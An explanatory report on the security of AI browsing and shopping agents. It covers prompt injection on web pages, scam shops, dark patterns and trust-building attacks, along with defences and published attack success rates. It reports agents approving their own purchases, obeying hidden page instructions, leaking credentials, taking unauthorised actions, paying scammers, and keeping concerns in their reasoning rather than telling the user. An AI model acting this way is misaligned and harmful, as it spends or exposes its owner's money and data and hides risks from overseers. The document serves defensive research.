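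No one can plan for everything an attacker might later put on a page, so the harness should also ask the owner to confirm, in clear terms, before the agent pays. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that a confirmation protects the owner only if it describes the action accurately. If the harness copies its description from a button on the page, an attacker can write "Confirm delivery address" on a button that places an order. The harness should instead take the seller's registered domain, the item, the total and the delivery address from the order it is about to send.

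The agent must also be unable to answer the question. Otherwise it could give its own approval, as agents did in Hossen's experiments.

When the owner refuses a purchase, such as a pump, the agent needs to know what the refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents look for another way to complete the task after a refusal. This is useful if the owner objects to one seller, but if the owner no longer wants a pump, the agent should stop shopping.

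## Hostile instructions on a page the agent has opened

Vetting links can't remove the risk of prompt injection, because an attacker can plant instructions in a review, comment or advertisement on a reputable site, or hack the site itself.

In an early demonstration described in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025), hidden text in a Reddit comment could make Perplexity's Comet leak private information. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes attacks by the security team at Brave, another browser maker, in which Comet fetched one-time passwords from the user's email after the user had asked only for a summary of a page. Blocking Reddit would stop attacks hidden in Reddit comments, but it would also keep the agent from reading useful comments there, such as one explaining which pump fits.

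### Injections on the live web

Criminals have begun to try this too. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns the security company found in 2026. In one, the attacker raised the search ranking of a site that posed as software documentation. The attacker used text hidden from human visitors to tell AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The key was worthless, and the visible page offered it to human developers as well.

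Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and tested it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so some of the other 22 might have paid on another run.

It's unclear whether any agent outside the test has paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, because a few dollars won't trigger a fraud alert or exceed an agent's spending limit. A prepaid card with $60 on it would not have stopped this payment.

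The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden text aimed at models that claimed the fake site was the official one. GPT-5.4 treated the fake site as official when the agent had read other websites but not the real DeBank, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the agent had read nothing else. No model did so when the real site was also in its context. Opening another page can therefore protect an agent, although it can also expose the agent to hostile instructions.

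Both campaigns ran on the attackers' own domains, where a blocklist or a check of the address might have caught them. They show that attackers are writing instructions for agents, but not how often injections appear on respectable sites. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports web injections found in the wild. A list of known campaigns doesn't show what share of pages contain injections, so the figure of one hostile page in a thousand remains an assumption.

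### Six browsers and a puzzle

The security firm LayerX tested a slower kind of manipulation, which it named BioShocking after a video game whose hero is brainwashed. It built a page with a puzzle game that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Chrome extension to win it. The agents worked out that they had to give wrong answers. The last stage led them to the user's work account on GitHub, where all six copied login details (harmless test data) and gave them to the attacker.

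LayerX notified most of the companies in October 2025 and Anthropic in January 2026, so the results describe products from that period. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic tried to fix it but failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies never replied (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

LayerX's six failures out of six can't be compared with the rates in Anthropic's own tests, which are all lower. LayerX built one scenario and doesn't report how many attempts it made, so its test shows that the attack was possible but shows little about how often it would work. The user had also asked the agent to play, so following the page's instructions was part of the task. That makes the attack harder to resist than a stray command in a pump review.

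LayerX recommends that agents raise an alarm when they read on a page that the normal rules no longer apply, but many harmless games and stories would also set off that alarm. LayerX also suggests that agents ask the user before copying anything from a signed-in account. This would have interrupted the attack and would rarely bother someone who is only solving a puzzle.

### Marking, scanning and blocking

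Once a page has loaded, a harness can mark its text as untrusted before the model reads it. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) found that the harness of the open-source agent Browser Use put the page at the end of the prompt, with no boundary around it and no warning about injections. That position added to the risk, because models tend to give the most weight to the beginning and end of a prompt. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

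Labelling web content as untrusted takes little effort and adds no delay, but the model still decides whether to follow the instructions on the page. In the Silent Egress experiment, labels stopped none of the attacks on the small model tested. A label wouldn't have helped much against BioShocking either, because the agent needed the page's instructions to play the game.

Scanning uses a second model, a classifier trained to recognise injections. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. When the classifier flags something, the system changes how Claude responds. Anthropic also trains Claude to resist injections.

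A classifier's quality matters a great deal. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the safeguards from its first browser preview cut the attack success rate only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent. An improved set cut it to 1.4 per cent.

The benchmark BrowseSafe tests whether a detector can find injections in web pages. Its successor, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), matches each attacked page with a harmless control and supplies both in the forms that agents read, such as HTML and screenshots. A detector that flags a page because it has a login form or a lot of hidden code will flag the control too. *BrowseSafe++* also records when a live system detected each injection, so a developer can train a detector on older attacks and test it on later ones.

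False alarms become a bigger problem as the agent reads more pages. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless pages, an agent that opens fifty of them has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags a fifteenth as many harmless pages, the chance is about 3 per cent.

These rates are invented, but their ratio comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes with it). According to the card, which doesn't include the rates themselves, updated safeguards produced 15 times fewer false positives in real traffic. They also let through about three attacks in 3,890, compared with about one before. That difference is small enough to be chance, and most users would probably accept it in exchange for so many fewer interruptions.

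The harness can also block actions. A page that triggers the classifier might still contain the right part number, so the harness could let the agent finish reading but stop it from typing, paying or opening another site. In Anthropic's auto mode, one classifier checks incoming content and another checks each action before the harness carries it out, whether or not the first has flagged anything. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both. Chrome's isolated critic similarly checks the agent's actions.

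*Building Browser Agents* argues that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate any type of attack. It concludes that even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how often the agent meets an attack and how much harm a successful one does.

### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic has published more figures on prompt injection in browsers than its main competitors. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The tests differ in their pages, attackers and harnesses.

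| Model or product | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome preview, August 2025 | 123 test cases, agent acting without approval | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 389 scenarios, 10 attacks on each | 0.49% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 129 harder scenarios, 10 attempts on each | 31.5% | 0.5%, later 0.08% |
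| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The same 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts on each, with attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called the 11.2 per cent in the first row a catastrophic failure rate. Anthropic didn't recommend letting the preview act without approval, and by default the preview asked users before taking risky actions. Willison thought it unreasonable to expect users to make those decisions well.

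Anthropic replaces its test with more complex pages and stronger attacks whenever its models have mastered the old one, so rates in the third column can be compared only within the same test. The roughly 60-fold rise between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 therefore does not show that Claude became easier to hijack. On the 389 scenarios, Opus 4.6's rate was about a tenth of Opus 4.5's 5.06 per cent. On the 129 scenarios, Opus 5's rate was less than an eighth of Opus 4.8's.

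The same safeguards don't protect every model equally. Without them, attacks in the 129 scenarios succeeded at similar rates against Claude Mythos 5 (29.7 per cent) and Opus 4.8 (31.5 per cent). With them, the rate was 6.5 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic responded by updating the safeguards, and the rate for Mythos 5 fell to zero on the same scenarios. The updated safeguards should do well on these scenarios because their developers had already seen the failures, so this result is weaker evidence of protection than a zero on new scenarios would be.

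The zero for Fable 5.1 comes from a different set of scenarios. The attackers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried the same attacks on newer models, including Fable 5.1. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

Most of the attacks that succeeded without safeguards hit an older model, Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. When a filter detects a request related to cybersecurity or biology, it passes the session to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that 20 of the 29 successful attacks came after such a switch, although Opus 4.8 handled only 11 per cent of attempts. The success rate was therefore about 17 per cent for those sessions and about 1 per cent for the sessions that stayed with Fable 5.1. A user who picks a robust model may get a less robust one without noticing. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November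 2026.

### What zero successes can show

Fable 5.1's rate of zero comes from 1,100 attempts, ten on each of 110 scenarios. If every attempt were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.27 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But attempts on the same scenario resemble each other. If we count only the scenarios, up to 2.7 per cent of similar scenarios could expose a weakness that the test missed.

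A better attacker might find more. In Anthropic's coding tests, the security company Gray Swan ran two versions of its automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios. It had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, the older version succeeded in 2.68 per cent of attempts and the newer one in 90.93 per cent. Scanning for injections reduced the newer version's success rate to 18.21 per cent.

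This test used coding agents, not browsing agents, and the attacker had the unusual advantages of training on the test scenarios themselves and making 200 attempts at each. A criminal writing a fake pump review doesn't know which model will read it and can't easily see why it failed. Still, the model was the same in both tests, so a low success rate depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model's resistance.

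### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI and Google have described their defences in detail, but there is no comparable series of attack success rates for Atlas or Chrome. VentureBeat, reporting on the Opus 4.6 system card, described Anthropic as the only developer that publishes such numbers. The Decoder reported that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It also suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers. Zero successful attacks across 129 scenarios that Anthropic had already used to improve its safeguards doesn't support that much optimism.

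The closest thing to a common test is a Gray Swan benchmark, built with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers. It covers coding, tool use and computer use through the screen, but has no separate browser category. In the edition that Anthropic reported in July 2026, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 20.0 per cent with 15 attempts. The rates for Opus 5 were 0.2 and 2.0 per cent. In a larger edition reported that September, the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 rose to 4.8 per cent. The most robust model from a developer other than Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2 per cent.

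These comparisons appear in Anthropic's own documents, though Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection and the others through their public services, which may have had such protections. If anything, that should have favoured the competitors. The results don't show how Atlas or Chrome would perform, because a browser adds its own checks around the model.

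### Why a rate needs its number of attempts

The same model can have very different attack success rates on the same test, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6 per cent of scenarios.

Which figure matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker who plants one review and leaves gets one attempt at each agent that reads it, while one who can rewrite the review every day, or plant a different one in each of 200 shops, gets many. The larger figure also applies to a developer with millions of users, because one of them will eventually encounter an attack that works.

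If an attack has a chance s of succeeding in each encounter, and encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in n encounters is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is 0.5 per cent, this chance is about 5 per cent over 10 encounters, 39 per cent over 100 and more than 99 per cent over 1,000.

If one page in a thousand is hostile, an agent would have to open about 100,000 pages to encounter 100 hostile ones. At fifty pages per errand, that is 2,000 errands. One household might take years to run that many, but the users of a popular browser would together run them very quickly.

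### When encounters are not independent

Successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios. Across the 389 scenarios, 6.40 per cent of individual attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded when the model used extended thinking, meaning that it reasoned at length before acting. If the ten attacks on each scenario had been independent and equally likely to work, at least one would have succeeded in about 48 per cent of scenarios. The actual share was 18.8 per cent, because several attacks worked in some scenarios and all ten failed in most.

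The same applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula predicts a 38 per cent attack success rate within 15 attempts, based on a single-attempt rate of 3.1 per cent, but the benchmark measured 20 per cent. An agent that has resisted one planted review will probably resist a copy of it in the next shop, so the risk from 100 encounters with similar attacks is lower than the 39 per cent figure.

Other kinds of dependence raise the risk:

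- An attacker who sees an attempt fail can improve the next one, so a rate measured on first attempts is too low for later ones.
- One page can prepare the agent for another. In the BioShocking test, the early puzzles did no harm by themselves, but they led up to the theft.
- Some browsers carry facts from one conversation into the next, as the Washington researchers found, so a false claim from Monday's page can affect Friday's purchase.

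With clustering, an attack that works on a particular model may work against nearly everyone who uses that model and visits the page. The average loss stays the same, but the losses come all at once, which is worse for a developer or a bank than losses spread over time.

### How many pages to open

In the earlier rule for opening a page, q was the chance that the page does harm. For injection, q is the share of pages that carry an attack multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. If one page in a thousand is hostile and 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed, q is 0.000005, far below the 0.0004 limit at which the agent signed in to a bank should start asking. If 30 per cent of attacks succeed, roughly as they did against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, q is 0.0003, just below the limit. Fraud and false information add to q separately.

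If the owner could lose $500, each page costs them an average of a quarter of a cent at the lower success rate and 15 cents at the higher one. The agent should keep opening pages as long as the next one is likely to save more than that.

Suppose shops' prices for the pump are spread evenly between $40 and $60 and the agent buys the cheapest it finds. After n pages, the lowest price averages 40 + 20/(n + 1) dollars, so one more page saves an average of 20/((n + 1)(n + 2)) dollars. The second page saves about $3.33, the eleventh about 15 cents and the thirtieth about 2 cents. If attacks succeed 30 per cent of the time, the agent should therefore stop after 11 shops. At 0.5 per cent, it can check all thirty, and its running costs will probably matter more than the risk.

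An agent should open fewer pages when hostile pages are more common in a particular search or when a hijacking could cost more. Zscaler's fake documentation appeared in searches for the software it claimed to describe. If one result in ten were hostile, even an agent hijacked by 0.5 per cent of hostile pages would lose an average of 25 cents per page and should stop after eight shops. If a hijacking could cost a company $1 million, each page would cost an average of $5, even with one hostile page in a thousand and the same 0.5 per cent rate. The warning in *Building Browser Agents* about tiny failure rates therefore makes much more sense for that company than for someone with a prepaid card.

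Separating the research from the purchase is a better way to reduce this risk than opening fewer pages, which may make the agent miss the cheapest pump or the comment explaining that the part number has changed. The agent can compare thirty shops in a logged-out session, where a hijacking might lose the owner $2. The harness then starts a new session that can pay through the owner's shop account, and passes it only the chosen shop's address, the part number and the price. A review planted on any of the other 29 pages never reaches this second session.

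## Scams and deceptive pages

Suppose the agent finds the right pump for $48 at an unfamiliar shop and pays, but the pump never arrives. Unlike an agent hijacked by prompt injection, this one lost the user's money by doing the task the user gave it.

Many defences against injection therefore don't help. A classifier that scans for hidden commands finds none. Chrome's critic would approve the purchase because it matches the owner's request. Blocklists can help, but Safe Browsing missed most of the phishing sites in the study described earlier. To avoid the loss, the agent has to judge whether the offer is honest.

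### Scam sites rebuilt for testing

Scam sites tend to disappear quickly, and an agent tested on a live one might pay real criminals. For ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues rebuilt such sites on their own computers. They collected 88,009 addresses that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported as scams, and recovered 9,152 complete pages, nearly half from an internet archive. They used these to build 363 scam sites in 26 languages, including fake shops, investment platforms, rental listings and job offers. As controls, they built 53 legitimate sites in the same way.

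Each test starts with the agent on a site and gives it an ordinary request, such as booking a rental. Every scam site shows at least one clear sign of fraud before the agent can take the final step, which might be paying, submitting a password or granting access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Wu and colleagues count the agent as deceived if it takes that step, whatever it tells the user. In a separate test, they ask each agent whether the site is legitimate or a scam.

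| Model | Deceived by scam sites | Completed tasks on legitimate sites | Recognised scam sites when asked | Called legitimate sites scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

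All six models completed nearly every task on the legitimate sites, so a failure to act doesn't explain the low deception rates. Several of the models, including Haiku and the Flash models, are their developers' lighter versions, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models.

Agents went ahead in 28 per cent of scams that requested a payment, but in only 2 per cent of those that requested credentials, card details or wallet access. No agent submitted a password, code or recovery phrase that the user had included in the request.

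Of the 363 scam sites, 186 deceived none of the six models and 13 deceived all of them. The most effective fifth accounted for 67 per cent of the deceptions. These sites looked like ordinary shops or services, asked for an ordinary payment, and often used a plausible domain under their own brand name. The fake pump shop is therefore close to the hardest kind of site for an agent to resist.

### Noticing a risk and paying anyway

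The six models were deceived in 492 of 2,262 runs. In 220 of those (45 per cent), the agent named a risk specific to the site before it went ahead. One agent noted that a site charged 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles, but paid it anyway. Another questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private owner, which under the site's terms would not count towards the rental, but still sent the money.

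After the warning sign appeared, agents opened a page with the site's terms, reviews, contact details or background in only 13 of the 492 runs. A monitor that read only the agent's messages would have missed most of the concerns. In 164 of the 220 deceived runs where the agent raised a concern near the end, the concern appeared in its reasoning but in none of its messages.

The agents identified 97 per cent of the scam sites when Wu and colleagues asked them directly, including 95 per cent of those that had deceived them. This resembles the knowledge-action gap that Dong and colleagues found with unreliable search results. But a direct question also prompts the agent to look for a scam, so the result doesn't show that agents had recognised the same risks while shopping. Their understanding was also often shallow. In a sample of 80 sites, they usually pointed out fake reviews or seals, but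 explained how the scam worked on only a third to a half of the sites.

Wu and colleagues suggest that some agents treat the user's request as permission to accept whatever terms the site sets. In 317 of the 354 deceived runs where the agent expressed any concern, it cited the user's request as its reason for continuing. When agents instead stopped and warned the user, they stated in 1,230 of 1,700 runs that the request did not authorise the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

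These are the agents' own explanations, which may not be the real causes. An agent might pay because it tends to finish tasks, and mention the request only as a justification. If agents took a spending limit as permission, they should go ahead more often when the request includes a budget, but the researchers found no clear link.

The deception rates also have limits. Wu and colleagues deliberately made the warning signs visible, and on about half of the scam sites they added the sign themselves, based on how that kind of fraud works. A fake shop on the live web may look normal until the parcel fails to arrive, so agents could do worse outside the test. They could also do better, because a shopping agent can normally choose from other sellers. The study had no human baseline, so we can't tell from it whether the pump's owner would have done better.

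### What a one-sentence warning did

Wu and colleagues then changed the test conditions for Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. The most effective change was adding one sentence to the user's request, which warned that some websites may be scams and told the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Deception fell from about 25 per cent to about 1 per cent, and on payment tasks from 34 per cent to 2 per cent.

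Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only one point. With that instruction, 77 runs changed from deceived to successful detection, but 61 changed in the opposite direction. The agents apparently needed reminding that the site might be dishonest more than that mistakes were costly.

The warning also lowered task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Suppose a scam costs the owner $60 and wrongly leaving an honest shop costs $1, the earlier value of a useful page. The warning then saves an average of 0.32 × $60, or $19.20, for each scam shop the agent visits and costs 3 cents for each honest one. It is worth including if more than about one shop in 640 is a scam. If only one in a thousand is, it loses about a cent per shop. However, the 3-point drop comes from just five failed tasks out of 159, and an agent with thirty shops to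 choose from loses much less than $1 by skipping one.

Hiding the site's address made little difference. Removing fake reviews, seals and team pages made agents slightly more likely to fall for the scam, perhaps because they had fewer clues, but the difference could be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other websites, but neither did in 100 runs. Another site might have helped, as the real DeBank site did in Zscaler's test.

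### Manipulation on ordinary sites

A genuine shop can also work against the user by delivering the product but adding an unwanted charge. It may add a warranty to the cart, hide the button that refuses a subscription, or display a countdown with no real deadline behind it. These interface designs, known as dark patterns, steer people towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks on saved copies of real websites. Each generated task also had a control version without the dark pattern. Agents completed at least 98.7 per cent of the controls and never produced the unwanted outcome. With the dark patterns, the unwanted outcome occurred in 60 to 79 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for people.

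*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) found no such gap. The researchers added dark patterns to 55 live websites and had 29 people and five agents shop on them. Most of the people thought the additions came from the websites. A third study, *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested six agents on four purpose-built sites called TrickyArena but did not compare them with people.

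| Study | Pages | Agents that fell for the dark pattern | People who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECEPTICON | Generated sites | 60–79% | 31% |
| DECEPTICON | Saved real sites | 55–71% | 33% |
| SusBench | Live sites with added patterns | 32–38% | 32.5% |
| TrickyArena | Purpose-built sites, one pattern at a time | 12–72% | Not tested |

People fell for about a third of the dark patterns in both DECEPTICON and SusBench, while agents' rates differed greatly between the two. GPT-5 fell for 71 per cent on DECEPTICON's generated sites and 32 per cent in SusBench. Since the model was the same, the pages or the agent software must explain most of the difference.

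False signs of popularity worked on agents in 60 to 94 per cent of DECEPTICON runs but only about 7 per cent of SusBench runs. The wording of the tasks may help explain the difference. Some DECEPTICON tasks asked for "the best" product, and an agent with little other evidence might reasonably count popularity in a product's favour. Both people and agents did badly with hidden information in SusBench, which people avoided 18 per cent of the time and agents 8 to 15 per cent.

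Telling agents about dark patterns helped less than the scam warning did in ScamWorld. Cuvin and colleagues gave agents definitions and examples, which made the patterns 12 per cent less effective on average. Having a separate model point out the suspicious element made the patterns 28.6 per cent less effective. The models were older than ScamWorld's, but the task is also harder. An agent only has to stop to avoid a scam, whereas to avoid an added warranty it has to notice the charge, remove it and finish the purchase. *Don't Click That* (2026) tries to train agents to do this.

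### Whether stronger agents are easier to fool

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. The patterns worked in 38.5 per cent of runs with the 3-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL and in 73.7 per cent with the 72-billion-parameter version (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). The share for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 37.6 to 71.2 per cent when it was given 16,384 tokens for reasoning instead of 256.

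Longer reasoning can do harm by giving an agent a plausible reason to trust a pop-up. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as classic marketing and bought a different air fryer. With a large budget, it closed the pop-up but later recalled it as a possible clue that the product was worthwhile, and bought the advertised one.

A weak agent can also avoid a trap because it never gets that far. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7 per cent of its tasks, and in about half of its runs it neither finished the task nor fell for the pattern. Other results in the same study don't fit the conclusion. o3's rate stayed about the same with more reasoning, and GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o on the generated sites.

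In TrickyArena, agents fell for a single dark pattern 41 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 72 per cent for Skyvern and 69 per cent for Browser Use, two of the agents that completed the most tasks, but only 12 per cent for Agent-E, a much weaker agent. This does not necessarily mean that more capable agents are easier to deceive. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs in which weak agents failed the task and avoided the pattern, and in most of them the agent had got stuck or given up before the pattern could work.

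Failure to finish tasks can't fully explain why the weak agents were fooled less often, because they were also fooled less often on the tasks they finished. The published figures imply that the pattern worked in 77 per cent of Browser Use's completed tasks and 28 per cent of Agent-E's, though Agent-E may have completed mostly easy tasks with fewer traps. All six agents in this comparison ran on GPT-4o, so the differences came from the software around the model and can't show whether stronger models are easier to fool.

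A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did better on the same 88 combinations of task and dark pattern. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) reports that the model completed 80.7 per cent of the tasks and that the dark pattern worked in 29.5 per cent of cases. The pattern worked in about a quarter of the tasks the model completed. Yang and colleagues used different agent software, which may account for some of the improvement. When a page combined several patterns, at least one worked in 54.4 per cent of runs.

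Newer models also improve unevenly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners well. But it consistently missed links that led to the wrong page and totals that exceeded the sum of the items, even with a rule to check the total. In one example, the shop raised the total to 120 per cent of the correct price.

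More capable agents are not reliably safer or easier to fool, so a developer who changes the model or the software around it needs to test the agent again.

### Requests that look like part of the task

Scammers often ask for something extra while the user's task is under way. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such requests in 500 tasks, including shopping, job applications and surveys. Each page was designed to persuade the agent to grant a permission, download a file, or reveal personal or sensitive information. Across five open-source agents running on GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time.

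Requests that looked like another step in the task worked best, succeeding 76 per cent of the time. In a test with a course registration form, agents complied 78.4 per cent of the time when the extra request was described as necessary for that course, 48.4 per cent when it referred to a different course, and 55 per cent when it had no explanation. An agent can apparently see a request as legitimate simply because it fits the task.

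As in ScamWorld, agents were more careful with sensitive data than with other requests. They still revealed data such as card and identity numbers in 56.4 per cent of attacks, compared with 2 per cent in ScamWorld. GPT-4o is much older than ScamWorld's models and the pages were different, so the comparison doesn't show how much models have improved.

A site can also earn an agent's trust before exploiting that trust. *The Long Con on the Web* tested coding agents in 56 simulated company systems. An attacker's website first gave the agent up to five pieces of correct help, which the agent could check. It then presented an unauthorised action, such as sending data outside the company or deleting files, as the next step. The agent could always complete its task without that action.

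Against OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded in 25 per cent of the systems without help and 85.7 per cent with five pieces of help. Against ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash, help raised the rate from 37.5 to 67.9 per cent. Across three agents, the average rate with five pieces of help was 71.4 per cent. The researchers tried each system up to twice and counted a success if either try worked.

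The researchers describe this as trust-like behaviour and don't claim to know what happens inside the model. The agent might trust the site more, or it might be more likely to continue after several successful steps. Giving the help on one site and making the harmful request on another would make it easier to tell these explanations apart. The attack also depended on the final page presenting the action as official policy. Without that framing, the success rate against Codex fell to 12.5 per cent, even after all five pieces of help.

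These were coding agents in company systems, but a browsing agent could come across a similar site. A repair guide might correctly explain how to test the dishwasher's pump and then send the agent to a dishonest seller. Agents can also find such guides through ordinary search. When the researchers put harmless help pages on the public web, ZCode found the right page in 46 of 56 tasks and used it in 43.

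### What the user's request authorises

The owner asked for a replacement pump for less than $60. That request allows the agent to compare shops and pay for a pump, but not to add a $10 warranty to a $48 pump, even though the total is only $58. The $60 limit applies to the price of the pump and doesn't give the agent permission to spend the remainder on something else.

Other cases are less clear. The owner probably expects to pay for delivery even if they didn't mention it, so an agent that questioned every extra charge would be tiresome. Similarly, most participants in Yan's study accepted the unrequested call to the airport.

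Yang and colleagues built a defence called Veer that works out what the user has authorised from the request alone. A web page can tell the agent which pump is cheapest, but it can't add to the user's permissions. If a shop has slipped a warranty into the cart, Veer works in four steps:

1. Before the agent clicks "checkout", Veer predicts what the click will do, including buying the warranty.
2. It compares that result with the request and finds that the owner didn't authorise the warranty.
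3. It plans how to remove the warranty while keeping the pump in the cart, then carries out the plan and checks that each step worked.
4. It hands control back to the agent, which completes the purchase.

On TrickyArena's single-pattern tasks, Veer cut GPT-5.6 Luna's susceptibility from 29.5 to 4.5 per cent and raised completion from 80.7 to 86.4 per cent. Blocking the checkout would also have avoided the warranty, but would have left the owner without the pump.

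*The Long Con on the Web* proposes that agents ask three questions before any sensitive action. Did the action come from the user or a system rule, or has the user explicitly approved it? Is it necessary, with no safer way to finish the task? Does the company's permission table allow it? If any answer is no, the agent rejects the action. With these questions in their system prompt, Codex and ZCode resisted every attack and completed every task.

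This perfect score comes from the same 56 scenarios, all of which had a safe way to finish. The researchers report no test against an adaptive attacker, and the rule depends on the model applying it correctly. A household also has no permission table, so the harness would have to infer one from the owner's request.

Wu, Hong and colleagues put their check outside the agent's model, in a Supervisor that intercepts each risky action. A second model then checks whether the page contradicts facts the user has provided and whether the task requires that kind of action or data. The Supervisor reduced the success rate of their attacks by 78.1 per cent, to roughly 15 per cent. On 500 harmless tasks, completion fell from 81.7 to 79 per cent and the agent took 7.7 per cent longer. Safety instructions in the prompt had almost no effect on completion, but protected the agents least.

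The Supervisor had unusually good information. In one job application, the prompt included a statement that the official process required no sensitive information, so a pop-up asking for an identity number contradicted the prompt. Few real users would think to include that detail. When the user's request was vague, such as only to complete a form, the Supervisor sometimes mistakenly approved a malicious field asking for private information.

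None of these checks would reliably stop the fake pump shop. The owner asked for a pump, the price is under $60, the cart contains nothing else, and the agent has to pay someone to get one. The owner has permitted the purchase, but the seller is lying, so checking authorisation isn't enough without a separate check on the seller. The agents in ScamWorld never consulted another site, even when they could, so the harness, not the agent, should look up the seller before allowing payment.

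## Training agents to be cautious

The ScamWorld agents recognised nearly every scam when asked about it, and a one-sentence warning stopped most of them from paying. Few users will add that sentence to every request, so developers try to train the model to be cautious by default.

Developers can use supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to imitate examples of good behaviour. URLGuard was trained this way, on addresses labelled with the reason each was malicious or harmless. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, often on simulated websites, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent eventually has little left to learn from a fixed set of hostile pages, so some developers also train an attacker model to produce new ones.

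### A checker for deceptive clicks

*Don't Click That* (May 2026) trains a second model to check the agent's clicks and leaves the agent itself unchanged. The checker receives a screenshot, the user's task and the spot the agent is about to click. It labels the click useful, useless or deceptive, and gives its confidence in that label. The click goes ahead only if it is labeled useful. Otherwise, the agent has to try something else.

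The researchers assembled 1,407 screenshots. Of these, 910 show normal pages and 497 contain a deceptive element, such as a fake download button. They collected 200 of the deceptive pages from real websites and generated the rest. Annotators marked the correct element on each page and any deceptive one, which was on average more than twice as large. Training then works like this:

1. Software places a click on the correct element, another on any deceptive element, and a third at random elsewhere.
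2. The checker labels each click. A correct label earns a reward equal to the checker's confidence, and a wrong one costs a multiple of it. The multiple is 10 for approving a deceptive click and 1 for rejecting a useful one, with adjustments for the size and position of the elements.
3. Another model studies the checker's mistakes and writes guidance, which goes into the checker's prompt.
4. The checker retries those cases along with some it had already got right, and the other model revises the guidance.

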